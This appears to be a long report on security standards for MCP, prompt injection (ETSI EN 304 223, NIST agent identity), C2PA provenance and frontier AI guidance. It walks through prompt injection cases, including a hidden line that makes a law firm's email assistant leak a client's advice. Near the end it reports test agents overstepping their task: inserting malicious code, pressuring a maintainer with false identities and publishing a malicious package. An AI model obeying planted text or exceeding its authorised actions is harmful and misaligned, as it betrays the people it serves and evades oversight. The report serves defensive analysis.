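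It nevertheless advises organisations on how to adopt MCP, mostly by recommending measures that compensate for the protocol's weaknesses. It recommends running tools in sandboxes with as few permissions as possible, keeping public and sensitive data apart, and treating the output of every tool as untrusted. It also recommends logging each tool call, searching internal networks for unauthorised servers, and choosing projects that are still maintained where possible, because developers have abandoned many popular servers.

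This is sensible advice, and a bank or a government department could follow most of it, but Maria could not because she has no security team. The NSA's report also gives her no simple way to tell whether her assistant's maker has taken these precautions. The NSA describes the tools that inspect MCP traffic for planted text as limited and immature.

The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, also published a paper on MCP security, with sections on human oversight, logging and governance. Its appendix treats an entirely local installation, a server for one customer and a server shared by many customers as separate cases. This division is useful because the main danger in a local installation is the program that the client starts, while on a shared server it is more important to keep customers' data separate.

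Dhamsania cites a comparison of the NSA's report with a list of ten MCP risks from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Only two of the ten concern the text an agent reads, and the other eight concern infrastructure such as credentials and permissions. Engineers therefore know how to reduce most of the listed risks. But the count doesn't measure how much harm each risk causes, and prompt injection can turn a small permissions mistake into a serious leak.

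### What the July 2026 release repaired

The July 2026 version is the largest revision since the launch, and part of it improves authorization. The main new check protects clients that use several login services. When Maria logs in to the repair service, it sends her client a short code, which the client exchanges for a token. An attacker who runs another login service may be able to get the client to send him that code. The new check requires the client to compare the name of the service that issued the response with the expected name, and to stop if they differ.

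The rule has a gap because a client must check the issuer's name if it is there, but login services only "should" include it. If Maria's repair service leaves the name out, her client has nothing to compare. In its May post on the draft of the July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the project said that an unspecified future version will expect clients to reject responses without the name, and it asked login services to start including it.

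The release also binds a client's credentials to the login service that issued them, so the client can't use them elsewhere. Servers may now send the user a question only while they are handling a request, which prevents unsolicited prompts. Because the protocol no longer has sessions, an attacker can no longer steal a session number from it and pose as the client. Servers that keep their own records between requests still have to protect those records.

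The first of two changes to how the maintainers revise the specification is a minimum of twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. The project immediately applied this rule to Dynamic Client Registration, the older method for registering clients with a login service, and named its replacement. The old method can therefore be removed at the end of July 2027 at the earliest. This is a better remediation path than the IETF's rules require, because developers know what to move to and the minimum time they have. But there is no final date, so the old method could remain for years. The Agentic AI Foundation presents the window as a guarantee of stability for businesses, but it also lets developers keep using a weak feature for another year.

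The second is that a proposal for the core specification can't become final until it has a matching test in the project's conformance suite. This should expose ambiguous rules early and make different products behave more consistently, one of the NSA's concerns. But the tests can't make a product safer than the specification requires. A server without a login can conform as long as authorization is optional, and a test can confirm that a tool description arrives intact but not that it is truthful.

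The three weaknesses now stand as follows:

| Weakness | After July 2026 | Stated next step |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization is optional and came late | Stronger rules for those who use it | Stricter issuer check, without a date |
| Clients run a configured command | No change to the launch mechanism | None, since Anthropic regards it as expected |
| Models may obey planted text | No change | Discussion in working groups, without a date |

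The protocol's authorization framework has used OAuth 2.1 since March 2025, and developers can still leave it out. The security company Akamai therefore overstated the change when it described the new release as forcing a move to strict OAuth 2.1 requirements. Akamai also warned of new risks that depend on how well developers implement the changes. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) goes further and argues that the new version moves enforcement from the protocol to developers. That is fair for session records, which each server now manages itself, but developers were responsible for consent and most access control from the start.

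The release also casts doubt on compatibility with existing software as an excuse for leaving weaknesses in place. Removing the opening exchange between client and server was one of the changes that people running large services had most requested, so the maintainers made it, knowing that some developers would have to rewrite their software. They could probably have accepted similar disruption to require authorization on every server that strangers can reach, while leaving local servers alone.

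### The schedule after July

The July version is still current. On 11 November 2026 the Model Context Protocol project announced that it would publish a new version every six months, with the next due on 30 March 2027. That is too soon to remove Dynamic Client Registration under the twelve-month rule, so the September 2027 release is the first scheduled one that could remove it.

Under the new timetable, a proposal that isn't ready moves to a later version and doesn't delay the others. In the last month before publication, the project accepts only critical security fixes and repairs to serious defects. If an SDK is late, the project will document the gap and publish the specification anyway. This is a sensible way to run software releases, but it doesn't let an unsolved security problem delay publication.

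Some maintainers are working on the remaining weaknesses. The Model Context Protocol has a security group, and the project's page about the group also lists work on labels for trusted and sensitive data and on "interceptors", which could inspect or block messages in transit. These might let Maria's assistant refuse to email anything from her tenants' records after it has read text from a stranger. They would limit the damage from a planted instruction but wouldn't make the model better at recognising one, and somebody would still have to decide which data to label and which messages to block.

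Meanwhile the maintainers are adding functions. On 10 November they published a draft extension for sending files between clients and servers. The host asks the user before it sends a file, but if no user is present, a policy set in advance for the agent determines whether the file is sent. Many companies want agents because nobody has to be present, and in those cases the specification's main safeguard against planted text is only as good as that policy.

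## AI security standards and prompt injection

Any application that gives a language model text written by strangers is vulnerable to prompt injection, whether or not it uses MCP. Standards bodies have begun to write security requirements for such applications. Most of these requirements concern how a company builds and documents its product, so a company can meet them and still sell an assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email.

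### Why SQL injection had a fix

Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by surname. The program behind it pastes whatever the customer types into a command in SQL, the language that most databases use. A customer who types "Jones" sees the orders for Jones. But if an attacker types a surname followed by a few characters of SQL, the database treats those characters as part of the command and shows him every order in the shop. This attack is called SQL injection, and attackers have used it against websites for nearly 30 years.

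The fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname and supplies the surname separately as data. The database can then only search for that surname, whatever text it contains, and the attacker's search finds nothing because no customer has that name.

Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and the text they are asked to process. A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. When an application asks a model to summarise an email, it joins the developer's instructions and the email into a single sequence. The developer can put markers around the email, and model makers can train a model to give the developer's instructions priority. But the markers are tokens too, and training makes the model more likely to follow that priority but does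 not guarantee it.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in the agency's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers who treat prompt injection like SQL injection will choose the wrong defences. He thinks there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix of the kind SQL injection has. This is a judgement about how current models work, and he doesn't claim to have proved that a model with separate channels for instructions and data is impossible.

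Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that no AI agent that browses the web was immune to prompt injection. A month later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Published defences reduce the number of successful attacks, but most fail against determined testers who adapt their attacks to them.

Prompt injection, like the forged signature, is therefore a failure with no known fix. SQL injection had a fix, the parameterised query, but many website owners had not yet applied it. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many sites, and it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults made the attacks rare. He fears the same pattern as companies add language models to most of their applications. This time the breaches could continue for longer, because even developers persuaded by them would have no equivalent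 fix to adopt.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an attacker tricks into using access the attacker lacks. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to design the rest of the system assuming that someone will confuse it. A developer should ask what the worst result would be if an attacker directly controlled every tool the model can use. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job if the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

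The main safeguards in this approach are ordinary software rules that limit the system's actions whatever the model produces. David C favours a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to the level of whoever supplied the text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the developer would let the stranger do, even if the email completely misled the model.

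He also recommends measures that make attacks harder, such as clearly marking outside text as data, and advises keeping logs detailed enough to reveal an attacker's early failed attempts. He is sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and he warns buyers about any product whose maker claims to "stop" prompt injection.

### What ETSI EN 304 223 requires

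David C organized his advice around a specification that ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published in April 2025 (ETSI, 2025). ETSI turned it into a European Standard, EN 304 223, at the end of that year. According to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, national standards bodies approved the new text, and ETSI published it on 15 January 2026. The standard is voluntary, and following it brings no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

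ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out 13 principles across five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Each principle has numbered provisions, which use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Many provisions apply to developers, who create or adapt an AI system, or to system operators, who run it in their organisation.

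The introduction to ETSI's standard lists indirect prompt injection as one reason AI needs its own security standard. None of the numbered provisions mentions it, but several cover it in general terms because they address adversarial attacks. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, and a planted instruction is such an input.

A provision can demand an outcome (something true of the product), a process (something the company does) or a disclosure (something it tells other people). These are the provisions that bear most directly on prompt injection, poisoning and residual risk:

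| Subject | Operative words | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | "shall ensure" that systems are designed and implemented "to withstand" them | Outcome |
| Access to other systems | "shall ensure" that permissions go no further than the function requires | Outcome |
| Threats in general | "shall analyse threats and manage security risks" | Process |
| Data and inputs | "shall apply checks and sanitisation" | Process |
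| Poisoned training data | "shall document" where public data came from and how the model uses it | Process |
| Signs of poisoning in use | "should analyse their logs" | Process, recommended |
| Threats that developers cannot resolve | operators "shall communicate this information to End-users" | Disclosure |
| Residual risk | "should continuously monitor and review" | Process, recommended |

The first row, which looks like the strongest protection, is limited because ETSI doesn't specify which attacks a system has to withstand or how often it may fail. The provision on residual risk weakens it further, because there ETSI asks readers to recognise that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after they have applied controls. Although each statement is reasonable separately, together they allow a supplier to argue that it designed the system to withstand attacks and that a successful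 attack was part of the remaining risk.

ETSI is more realistic about data poisoning. It accepts that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. So it requires them to keep records of their public training data, and recommends noting each web page and the date they collected it. When someone reports a poisoned page, the developer can check whether it was in the training data. Every developer can keep such records, although they don't prevent poisoning.

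ETSI's disclosure rule is better than most rules in the earlier cases. If developers find a threat they can't resolve, they have to tell the operators, who have to tell the users. ETSI recommends that this notice describe the risk, its possible effects and what to do about it. NIST's warning about text-message codes also has to reach users. But unlike NIST, ETSI doesn't require operators to offer an alternative or to prepare for the risk becoming unacceptable.

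None of these provisions is a remediation path for prompt injection. ETSI's standard requires developers to supply security updates "where possible" and to have contingency plans for risks that they can't patch. It doesn't make anyone responsible for finding a better defence, or specify any event that would reopen the standard. In January IDM reported that ETSI was preparing a companion report on generative AI, but prompt injection was not among the subjects IDM listed, which were deepfakes, misinformation, disinformation, confidentiality and copyright.

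### The case for process requirements

ETSI has good reasons to rely on process requirements. An outcome requirement needs a test, and testers can only try the attacks they have thought of. If the standard required an assistant to resist every planted instruction, no product that reads strangers' emails could conform. If it required 95% resistance, an attacker could still get through by sending more emails. Process requirements at least make suppliers look for the problem, and they remain valid when attacks change.

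A company can carry out a required process badly and still conform to the standard. ETSI requires a security assessment before release, but it sets no pass mark and only recommends independent testers. A supplier that spent an afternoon attacking its own product could therefore conform, as could one that spent six months. Operators also choose their controls according to cost and their own tolerance for risk.

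Outcome requirements are more practical when they apply to the system around the model. An inspector can verify that an assistant is unable to send a customer's file to an outside address without approval, because ordinary software enforces that limit and ordinary tests can check it, whereas she can't verify that a model will never obey a planted instruction. ETSI's provision on permissions comes close to such a system-level requirement. Its weakness is that the permissions depend on the product's function, which the supplier defines.

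NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), which covers the same attacks, contains no requirements, so the choice between process and outcome doesn't arise. It is a taxonomy that sorts attacks into types and lists the known mitigations with their limits. Apostol Vassilev and colleagues published the current edition in March 2025. They caution that existing mitigations for prompt injection don't give full protection, and suggest that designers assume such attacks are possible wherever a model reads untrusted material. Their advice is much the same as the NCSC's, and plainer than anything in ETSI's provisions. ETSI's standard refers readers to the taxonomy's 2023 edition, which NIST had replaced almost nine months before ETSI adopted the standard.

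### An audit that counted 136 concerns

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), a preprint, tries to measure how much vague requirements of this kind matter. It examines NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the UK data protection regulator's AI risk toolkit, and ALTAI, a self-assessment list for trustworthy AI written for the European Commission. The paper acknowledges that none of the three is a security standard, but argues that many organisations treat them as security guides.

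Five researchers read each document line by line and recorded a concern wherever following a recommendation as written could weaken security. For example, NIST's framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, and the UK toolkit suggests that organisations map how data moves through a system but doesn't require it. The researchers then rated each concern from 1 to 5 for likelihood of harm and from 1 to 4 for severity, and multiplied the two to get a risk score of up to 20.

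The analysis identified 136 concerns: 78 in NIST's framework, 30 in the UK toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. The largest group, with 60 concerns, came from processes that a document mentions but doesn't explain. Average risk scores were between 9 and 11 for all three documents.

The ratings depend heavily on judgement. The researchers mostly agreed with one another, but this shows only that they applied their categories in the same way. Four industry experts reviewed a selection of the concerns, mostly those rated most serious, and rejected 12. The researchers didn't estimate how many problems they had missed. They also assessed each document alone, although a real company would use it alongside other security rules. A raw count of concerns also penalises detail, since a longer document has more sentences to object to.

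The percentages are even less reliable. The abstract reports that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed, but the paper defines that measure as the share of concerns rated high or extremely high, which doesn't show whether anyone has addressed them. The paper is also inconsistent about the figure. It rates 49 of NIST's 78 concerns at those levels, which is about 63%, and its discussion section gives 56.41%. One table also swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI.

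The paper's scores therefore don't support ranking the three frameworks or claiming that compliance leaves a particular percentage of risk. Its examples are more useful, because a reader can open NIST's framework, find an undefined limit and see that two companies could interpret it differently. The audit did not cover EN 304 223, but companies could also differ in how they interpret that standard's phrases "where possible" and "in line with their corporate risk tolerance".

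### An email assistant that conforms

Suppose Helen is a solicitor in a small law firm, and the firm buys an AI assistant for its shared mailbox. The assistant reads incoming emails, searches past correspondence and answers routine questions without waiting for a solicitor. The supplier advertises that it meets EN 304 223, and it has done the work conscientiously:

- It trained its developers in AI security and included prompt injection in its threat analysis.
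- It recorded where its training data came from and checks incoming emails for suspicious instructions.
- It hired independent testers and fixed most of what they found.
- It gave the assistant permission to read the mailbox, search it and send replies, and nothing else.
- It warned the firm in writing that the assistant may sometimes follow instructions hidden in an email, and the firm passed the warning on to its staff.

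One of Helen's clients is getting divorced. The client's husband emails the firm to ask about its opening hours, and adds a line in tiny grey type asking the assistant to include the firm's latest advice to his wife in its reply. The filter misses the line. The assistant searches the mailbox, finds Helen's letter, and sends him the opening hours with a summary of the advice.

It is hard to find a provision that the supplier broke. The assistant used only the permissions it needed for its function. The logs recorded the search and the reply, so the firm can find out what happened, but the husband has already read the summary. The firm could point to the requirement that systems withstand adversarial attacks. The supplier would answer that it designed and tested the assistant to withstand them, and that the standard allows for some remaining risk. Under the firm's stricter reading, no assistant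 of this kind could conform, and ETSI seems unlikely to have meant to exclude them all.

The client whose letter leaked is in the worst position, because no provision required anyone to warn her. The supplier warned the firm, and the firm warned Helen. ETSI's disclosure rule covers end-users, the people who use the system. For others affected by an incident, ETSI only recommends support during and after it.

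The firm can infer from the supplier's claim of conformance that the supplier has thought about AI attacks, keeps records, has a plan for incidents and must acknowledge problems it can't solve. A supplier that had done none of this would probably be worse. But the firm can't infer how often planted instructions succeed or how much an attacker gets when one does, and it needed to know both before it connected the assistant to confidential mail.

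The NCSC's rule about privileges would have stopped this attack. While reading the husband's email, the assistant would have had only the access that the firm would give the husband, which doesn't include searching his wife's correspondence. It could still have told him the opening hours. But it also couldn't look up a genuine client's file to answer her question, at least until the firm had confirmed who she was. The firm can't buy a model that ignores every planted instruction, but it can choose how much convenience to give up to limit the damage. Letting the model search confidential letters is therefore a deliberate trade-off. EN 304 223 leaves that trade-off to the supplier and the operator and doesn't require them to explain it to the client.

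### NIST's tenets for agent identity

NIST is working on access rules of this kind. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project on how organisations should identify AI agents and control what they may do, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked for comments on topics including how to prevent prompt injection and limit its effects, and about 650 people and organisations replied by email. Ryan Galluzzo, a co-author, later told a conference that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when NIST starts such work (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*).

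In August the project published a blog post, NIST's *Back to the Future*, about mistakes it was already seeing. For example, people were sharing their passwords with agents, so nobody could tell afterwards whether the person or the agent had acted. The post also warns against relying on human approval for everything, because users who are asked too often learn to click "allow" without reading. With 80 replies a day to approve, Helen might well have approved the one to the husband.

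Ten design tenets from NIST followed on 27 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets say that each agent should have its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Under the tenets, an agent should have as little access as possible, for a limited time, and someone should be able to revoke that access. People should step in when the stakes are high, and the system should keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't alter.

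The tenet most relevant to prompt injection separates what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. The model can propose any action, but separate software with fixed rules allows or refuses it. According to NIST, "guardrails alone are insufficient", and preventing a confused deputy takes several of the tenets together.

These measures would help the law firm only if someone wrote the right rule. A system could give the assistant its own identity, a pass that expires in ten minutes and a perfect record of its actions, and still let it search the whole mailbox and reply to anyone. The husband's request would then pass every check, because the firm installed the assistant to search and reply. To block the request, the rule would have to depend on whose email prompted the search. The firm could write such a rule, but it would have to decide in advance which correspondents may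 receive which information, and a small firm may never have written that down even for its human staff.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations in business and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide with example systems and details of how to build them. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, the part of NIST that runs the project, will use commercially available products and share what it learns with the bodies that write the standards.

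NIST's plan is closer to a remediation path than anything in EN 304 223, because NIST has named the gap, the organisation that will work on it and the next two steps, but it has not set a date. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE still lists the work as "Soliciting Comments" and promises to release material and review feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies have had to use for AI since September 2026.) According to Galluzzo, most of the people who replied to NIST want to extend existing identity standards, and a smaller group wants something new. Extending them would be quicker, and companies could start now with short-lived passes and narrower permissions, for which standards already exist.

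## C2PA and the labelling of AI-generated media

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, has written a specification for attaching a signed record to pictures, video, sound and documents. The record shows where a file came from and how it has been edited. Anyone can delete the record, and a record that passes every check can still accompany a misleading picture. C2PA addresses deletion by adding two more techniques, which are also imperfect. The EU's code on labelling AI-generated content takes much the same approach.

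### How a Content Credential works

C2PA (2025) designed its record, called a Content Credential, for "opt-in" use, so nobody has to attach one. If Leon asks an AI image generator for a photograph of his town's footbridge lying in the river, the image may come without a Content Credential.

1. The generator writes a set of statements, for example that an AI model created the picture, which product it was, and when.
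2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short value that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and adds this to the record. The hash ties the record to that picture.
3. It signs the record with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the key's owner, in this case the company behind the generator.
4. If Leon crops the picture in an editor that supports C2PA, the editor adds a second record, which describes the crop, refers to the first record, and has its own hash and signature.
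5. A viewer's software checks the signature, recomputes the hash, and checks that the certificate traces back to an issuer on a list of trusted ones.

The hash no longer matches if someone changes the picture without adding a new record, and the signature fails if they change the record. The checks therefore work well against a forger who alters the file but leaves the old record attached.

Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, *Content Credentials*, dates from January 2026. *AI Content Provenance is Gaining Momentum* (2026), a post by the web content delivery company Fastly, describes version 2.4 as the latest and the specification as effectively an industry baseline. Fastly sells support for C2PA, but the description seems fair.

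### A picture that loses its record

Leon posts his picture on a local forum, which shrinks images so that its pages load faster. Fastly, a content delivery company, strips embedded information from images by default to make the files smaller. *Preserve Content Credentials*, a help page from Cloudflare, another delivery company, describes a setting that keeps the records and warns that Cloudflare always discards them when the setting is off. The forum's owner has never heard of the setting, so the picture loses its record.

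When software finds no C2PA record for an AI-generated picture, it has nothing to check and shows no label. A real photograph from an ordinary camera would also appear without a label, so the viewer would see no difference.

C2PA is better suited to helping publishers vouch for their own photographs than to exposing AI-generated images meant to deceive, because viewers can't conclude anything from a missing record. A newspaper that wants readers to trust its photographs has good reason to keep their records intact, but someone trying to pass off a generated image as real can remove its record by taking a screenshot.

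A forum that resizes uploaded images can accidentally strip their C2PA records. Its owner can prevent this by using a service such as Cloudflare or Fastly, which can keep the record and add a signed entry for the resizing. Deliberate removal has no known fix, because anyone who holds a file can make a copy without the label.

C2PA's *Content Credentials* strongly encourages software makers to let creators control whether certain details go into the record. C2PA has a good reason for this, since a woman who films a police beating may be in danger if the file identifies her.

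### A valid record of a misleading picture

A second weakness is that a valid signature doesn't make the content true. If Leon prints his picture and photographs the print with a C2PA camera, the record will correctly show that the camera took a photograph that afternoon, but not that the bridge is still standing.

C2PA's guiding principles, which its specification quotes, openly rule out "value judgments" about whether a file's history is good or bad. The specification covers only whether the statements about that history belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with. This limit is reasonable, because no signature can establish whether a bridge shown in a photo really collapsed. But a viewer is unlikely to have read the guiding principles, and may well take a badge that reads "verified" to mean that the picture is true.

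*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a short white paper based on a longer technical study, warns that C2PA may mislead users, platforms and policymakers who rely on it too early. It calls C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. This advice is sound for a court that has only the C2PA record to go on, but less persuasive for a newspaper that also knows its photographer and checks the story in other ways.

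C2PA has also published guidance on security threats, titled "C2PA Security Considerations". The guidance sets no requirements, so a company can conform to the specification without following it. It doesn't estimate how likely each threat is, because that depends on where people use the technology.

To assess harms to people, a C2PA task force adapted a Microsoft framework and a human rights method from BSR, a consultancy, and gave particular attention to communities that already face similar harms. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* matches these harms with responses inside and outside the specification. One of its concerns is that the public already tends to trust professionals over amateurs and marginalised groups. C2PA could make this worse. If viewers learn to distrust any media without a provenance record, they may not believe a witness whose old phone cannot create one. The suggested responses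 are to keep assessing harms and to engage with the affected communities, which is sensible but would not help the witness when she posts her video.

### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

The third weakness is that a trusted device can sign something it shouldn't. This happened to Nikon in 2025, days after the company launched C2PA on the Z6III camera.

Nikon released new firmware for the Z6 III on 27 August and promoted its Authenticity Service as a way to make images more credible (Nikon, 2025). Registered photographers received certificates that let their cameras sign pictures. One owner, Adam Horshack, then tested the camera's Multiple Exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025), he found that he could combine signed and unsigned photos into one image that the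 camera would authenticate.

He also wrote an encoder that converted images into files the camera would accept as its own raw files. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* describes how he placed the images in the shell of a file from another camera and used the multiple-exposure feature to get a signed result. The signature was genuine and the hash matched, so checking software would find nothing wrong.

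Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that later that month Nikon emailed registered users and stopped issuing certificates. It also invalidated every certificate it had issued since the launch, so photographers who had used the camera honestly that week lost the proof for their pictures too.

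Even after this, heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites still accepted the falsified images. It agreed with PetaPixel that Nikon could not solve the problem alone. Revoking a certificate protects viewers only if their software checks for revocations.

Nikon reacted much faster than NIST, which kept Dual_EC_DRBG for six years after the 2007 presentation, partly because the flaw was in one feature of one camera, where an engineer could find and correct it. But C2PA relies on many cameras and programs to sign only what they should, and a mistake in any of them can produce false records that look trustworthy. Nikon was also somewhat lucky that Horshack published what he found, since a forger would have kept it secret.

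### Finding a lost record again

C2PA addresses stripping by storing a copy of the record online and giving viewers two ways to find it. Before Leon's generator releases the picture, it embeds an identifier in the pixels as an invisible watermark. It also computes a fingerprint, a summary of how the picture looks. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint stays nearly the same when someone shrinks or compresses the picture. If the attached record is missing, Amina's software can read the watermark and look up the identifier. If it can't read the watermark, it can search for a stored picture with a similar fingerprint.

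| Technique | What it adds | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Detailed history that nobody can alter unnoticed | Stripping, or a screenshot |
| Invisible watermark | A link to the record that travels inside the picture | Deliberate removal, or heavy editing |
| Stored fingerprint | A way to search without any mark in the picture | Heavy editing, a similar-looking picture, or a database that is offline |

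The better image watermarks usually survive compression, resizing and modest cropping, which are most of the changes a forum or messaging app makes to a picture. They do much worse against someone trying to remove them. In one well-known attack, the attacker adds noise to the picture and has another AI model redraw it, which can destroy the watermark but leave the picture looking the same. Researchers have also copied watermarks onto other pictures, so a prankster might make a real photograph of a collapsed bridge appear AI-generated. Watermarks in text are weaker still, because rewording a passage replaces the words that carry the mark.

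Combining techniques helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose websites strip the record from 80% of the pictures people share, and ordinary processing destroys the watermark in 5%. If the two failures are independent, only 4% of pictures lose both, compared with the 80% that lose the record. But the failures are not independent when a determined hoaxer causes both. He strips the record, then has a model redraw the picture until a public detector no longer finds the watermark. The combination is only a little stronger against him than the watermark alone.

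Leon could also avoid all this with a freely available model that adds no marks in the first place.

### The EU's two-layer rule

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, sets out how providers can do this. It acknowledges that in most cases "no single marking technique suffices" to meet all four requirements.

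Companies that sign the code have to mark pictures, video and sound with at least a digitally signed record in the file and an invisible watermark. Fingerprints are optional and aren't sufficient on their own. IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, points out that C2PA is the only technology that fits the rule on signed records, although the code doesn't name it.

The rule has exceptions where a second layer is impossible or unnecessary. Plain text can't carry a signed record, so passages longer than 200 tokens need only a watermark and very short ones need nothing. A product that keeps its output inside a closed environment, mainly for instruction, can also use one layer. A company may restrict its detector for text watermarks to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, because the results can be misleading. The drafters judged that forensic detection,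 which looks for signs of AI in content that has lost its marks, was not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

The code's response to stripping is weaker. Signatories have to preserve records in material that people feed into their systems, forbid tampering in their terms of use, and not sell tools for removing the marks. But the code acknowledges that they can't guarantee what others do, and it only encourages online platforms to preserve the records, so Leon's forum can go on discarding them. Leon probably doesn't have to label the picture either, because the Act's labelling duty for deepfakes falls on "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

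If the generator's maker has signed the code, the picture should contain a watermark, which Amina can check free of charge. At first, though, she would have to guess which company's detector to try, because the code gives providers until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. The law firm commentary *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (Freshfields, 2026) lists the accepted methods, including a common way to route queries, a readable signpost in the content and a shared detector. The code's second draft would have required a publicly readable watermark for pictures, sound and video, which would probably have been simplest for Amina, but the final version makes it one option among several.

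The code is in force and offers a voluntary way to comply with a legal duty. It was published on 10 June 2026, and the Commission found it adequate on 8 July. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August. Faegre Drinker (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems that were already on the market, and puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. By 18 November the European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. The signatories include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Midjourney and xAI, which both offer image generators, were not on the list.

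Signing the code gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard, which carries a presumption of conformity. In its opinion, as quoted in Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*, the Commission allows companies to rely on the code but adds that following it isn't "conclusive evidence of compliance". This caution is sensible because there is no agreed way to measure how well the marking works. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories can use their own documented tests, which the authorities may review. Two companies could therefore both add a watermark and a signed record, yet differ greatly in how likely those marks are to survive.

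### A repair for accidents only

Watermarking and the code together come close to a remediation path for records stripped by accident. Engineers know how to recover a record through a watermark, the code makes providers responsible for marking and detection, and February 2027 is a firm date for making the detectors work together. The remaining gap is that platforms don't have to look for a watermark or show a label.

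Labelling doesn't prevent someone from deliberately removing the label, but it makes a hoax take more effort and will catch people who don't bother to remove it. IPTC believes no technical solution currently meets all four of the law's criteria. The code is more optimistic about combining solutions, but only "in so far as this is technically feasible", so a company can comply even if a skilled attacker can erase its marks.

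The code requires the two layers only "so long as" no single technique is good enough. A company can switch to a single technique if it proves to the authorities that the new method performs at least as well. The European Commission's AI Office will also review the code at least every two years. ETSI's AI security standard has no comparable trigger for prompt injection. But the code makes work on better marking techniques optional for signatories and doesn't make anyone else responsible for it.

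Extra layers such as watermarks don't protect against a false record with a valid signature, and they may make it last longer. If one of Horshack's test pictures had carried a watermark linked to its record, a viewer's software would have recovered the record and Nikon's signature even after a website stripped them.

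## Frontier AI guidance where no reliable fix exists

Nikon could suspend its signing service while it dealt with one feature of one camera. When an AI agent escapes a test environment and breaks into a real company's computers, engineers can fix the vulnerability it used, but they don't know how to train a model that will never exploit another. Governments and developers are publishing guidance for frontier AI anyway, and much of it covers how companies can contain failures that nobody can yet prevent.

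### Who writes the guidance

Few frontier AI guidance documents are standards. Government agencies write some of them, independent experts draft others at a government's request, and developers write "frontier safety frameworks" about their own models. None of them needs a vote by national standards bodies, as at ISO, or a Last Call, as at the IETF. An agency can therefore publish quickly and replace the text when the technology changes. But no standards committee has agreed on what it means for a company to say it follows such guidance.

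Formal standards are further off, and those the European Commission requested for the AI Act don't cover general-purpose models. In the US, the tasks of NIST's unit for advanced AI include writing guidelines and helping industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The unit is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which gives it a reason to prefer voluntary texts.

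### Three failures without a reliable repair

The first failure is that agents sometimes act outside the task they were given. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions against real projects or people. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, describes one agent that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the result does not show how often products on sale would fail this way.

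Anthropic's figures look very different. It reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems, or about one in every 47,000 runs, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic's agents were mostly in environments with no route to the outside, while the institute's agents had one. A rare failure also matters more when a developer runs hundreds of thousands of tests. In one of Anthropic's three cases, a model published a malicious package to a public registry, and real machines downloaded and ran it.

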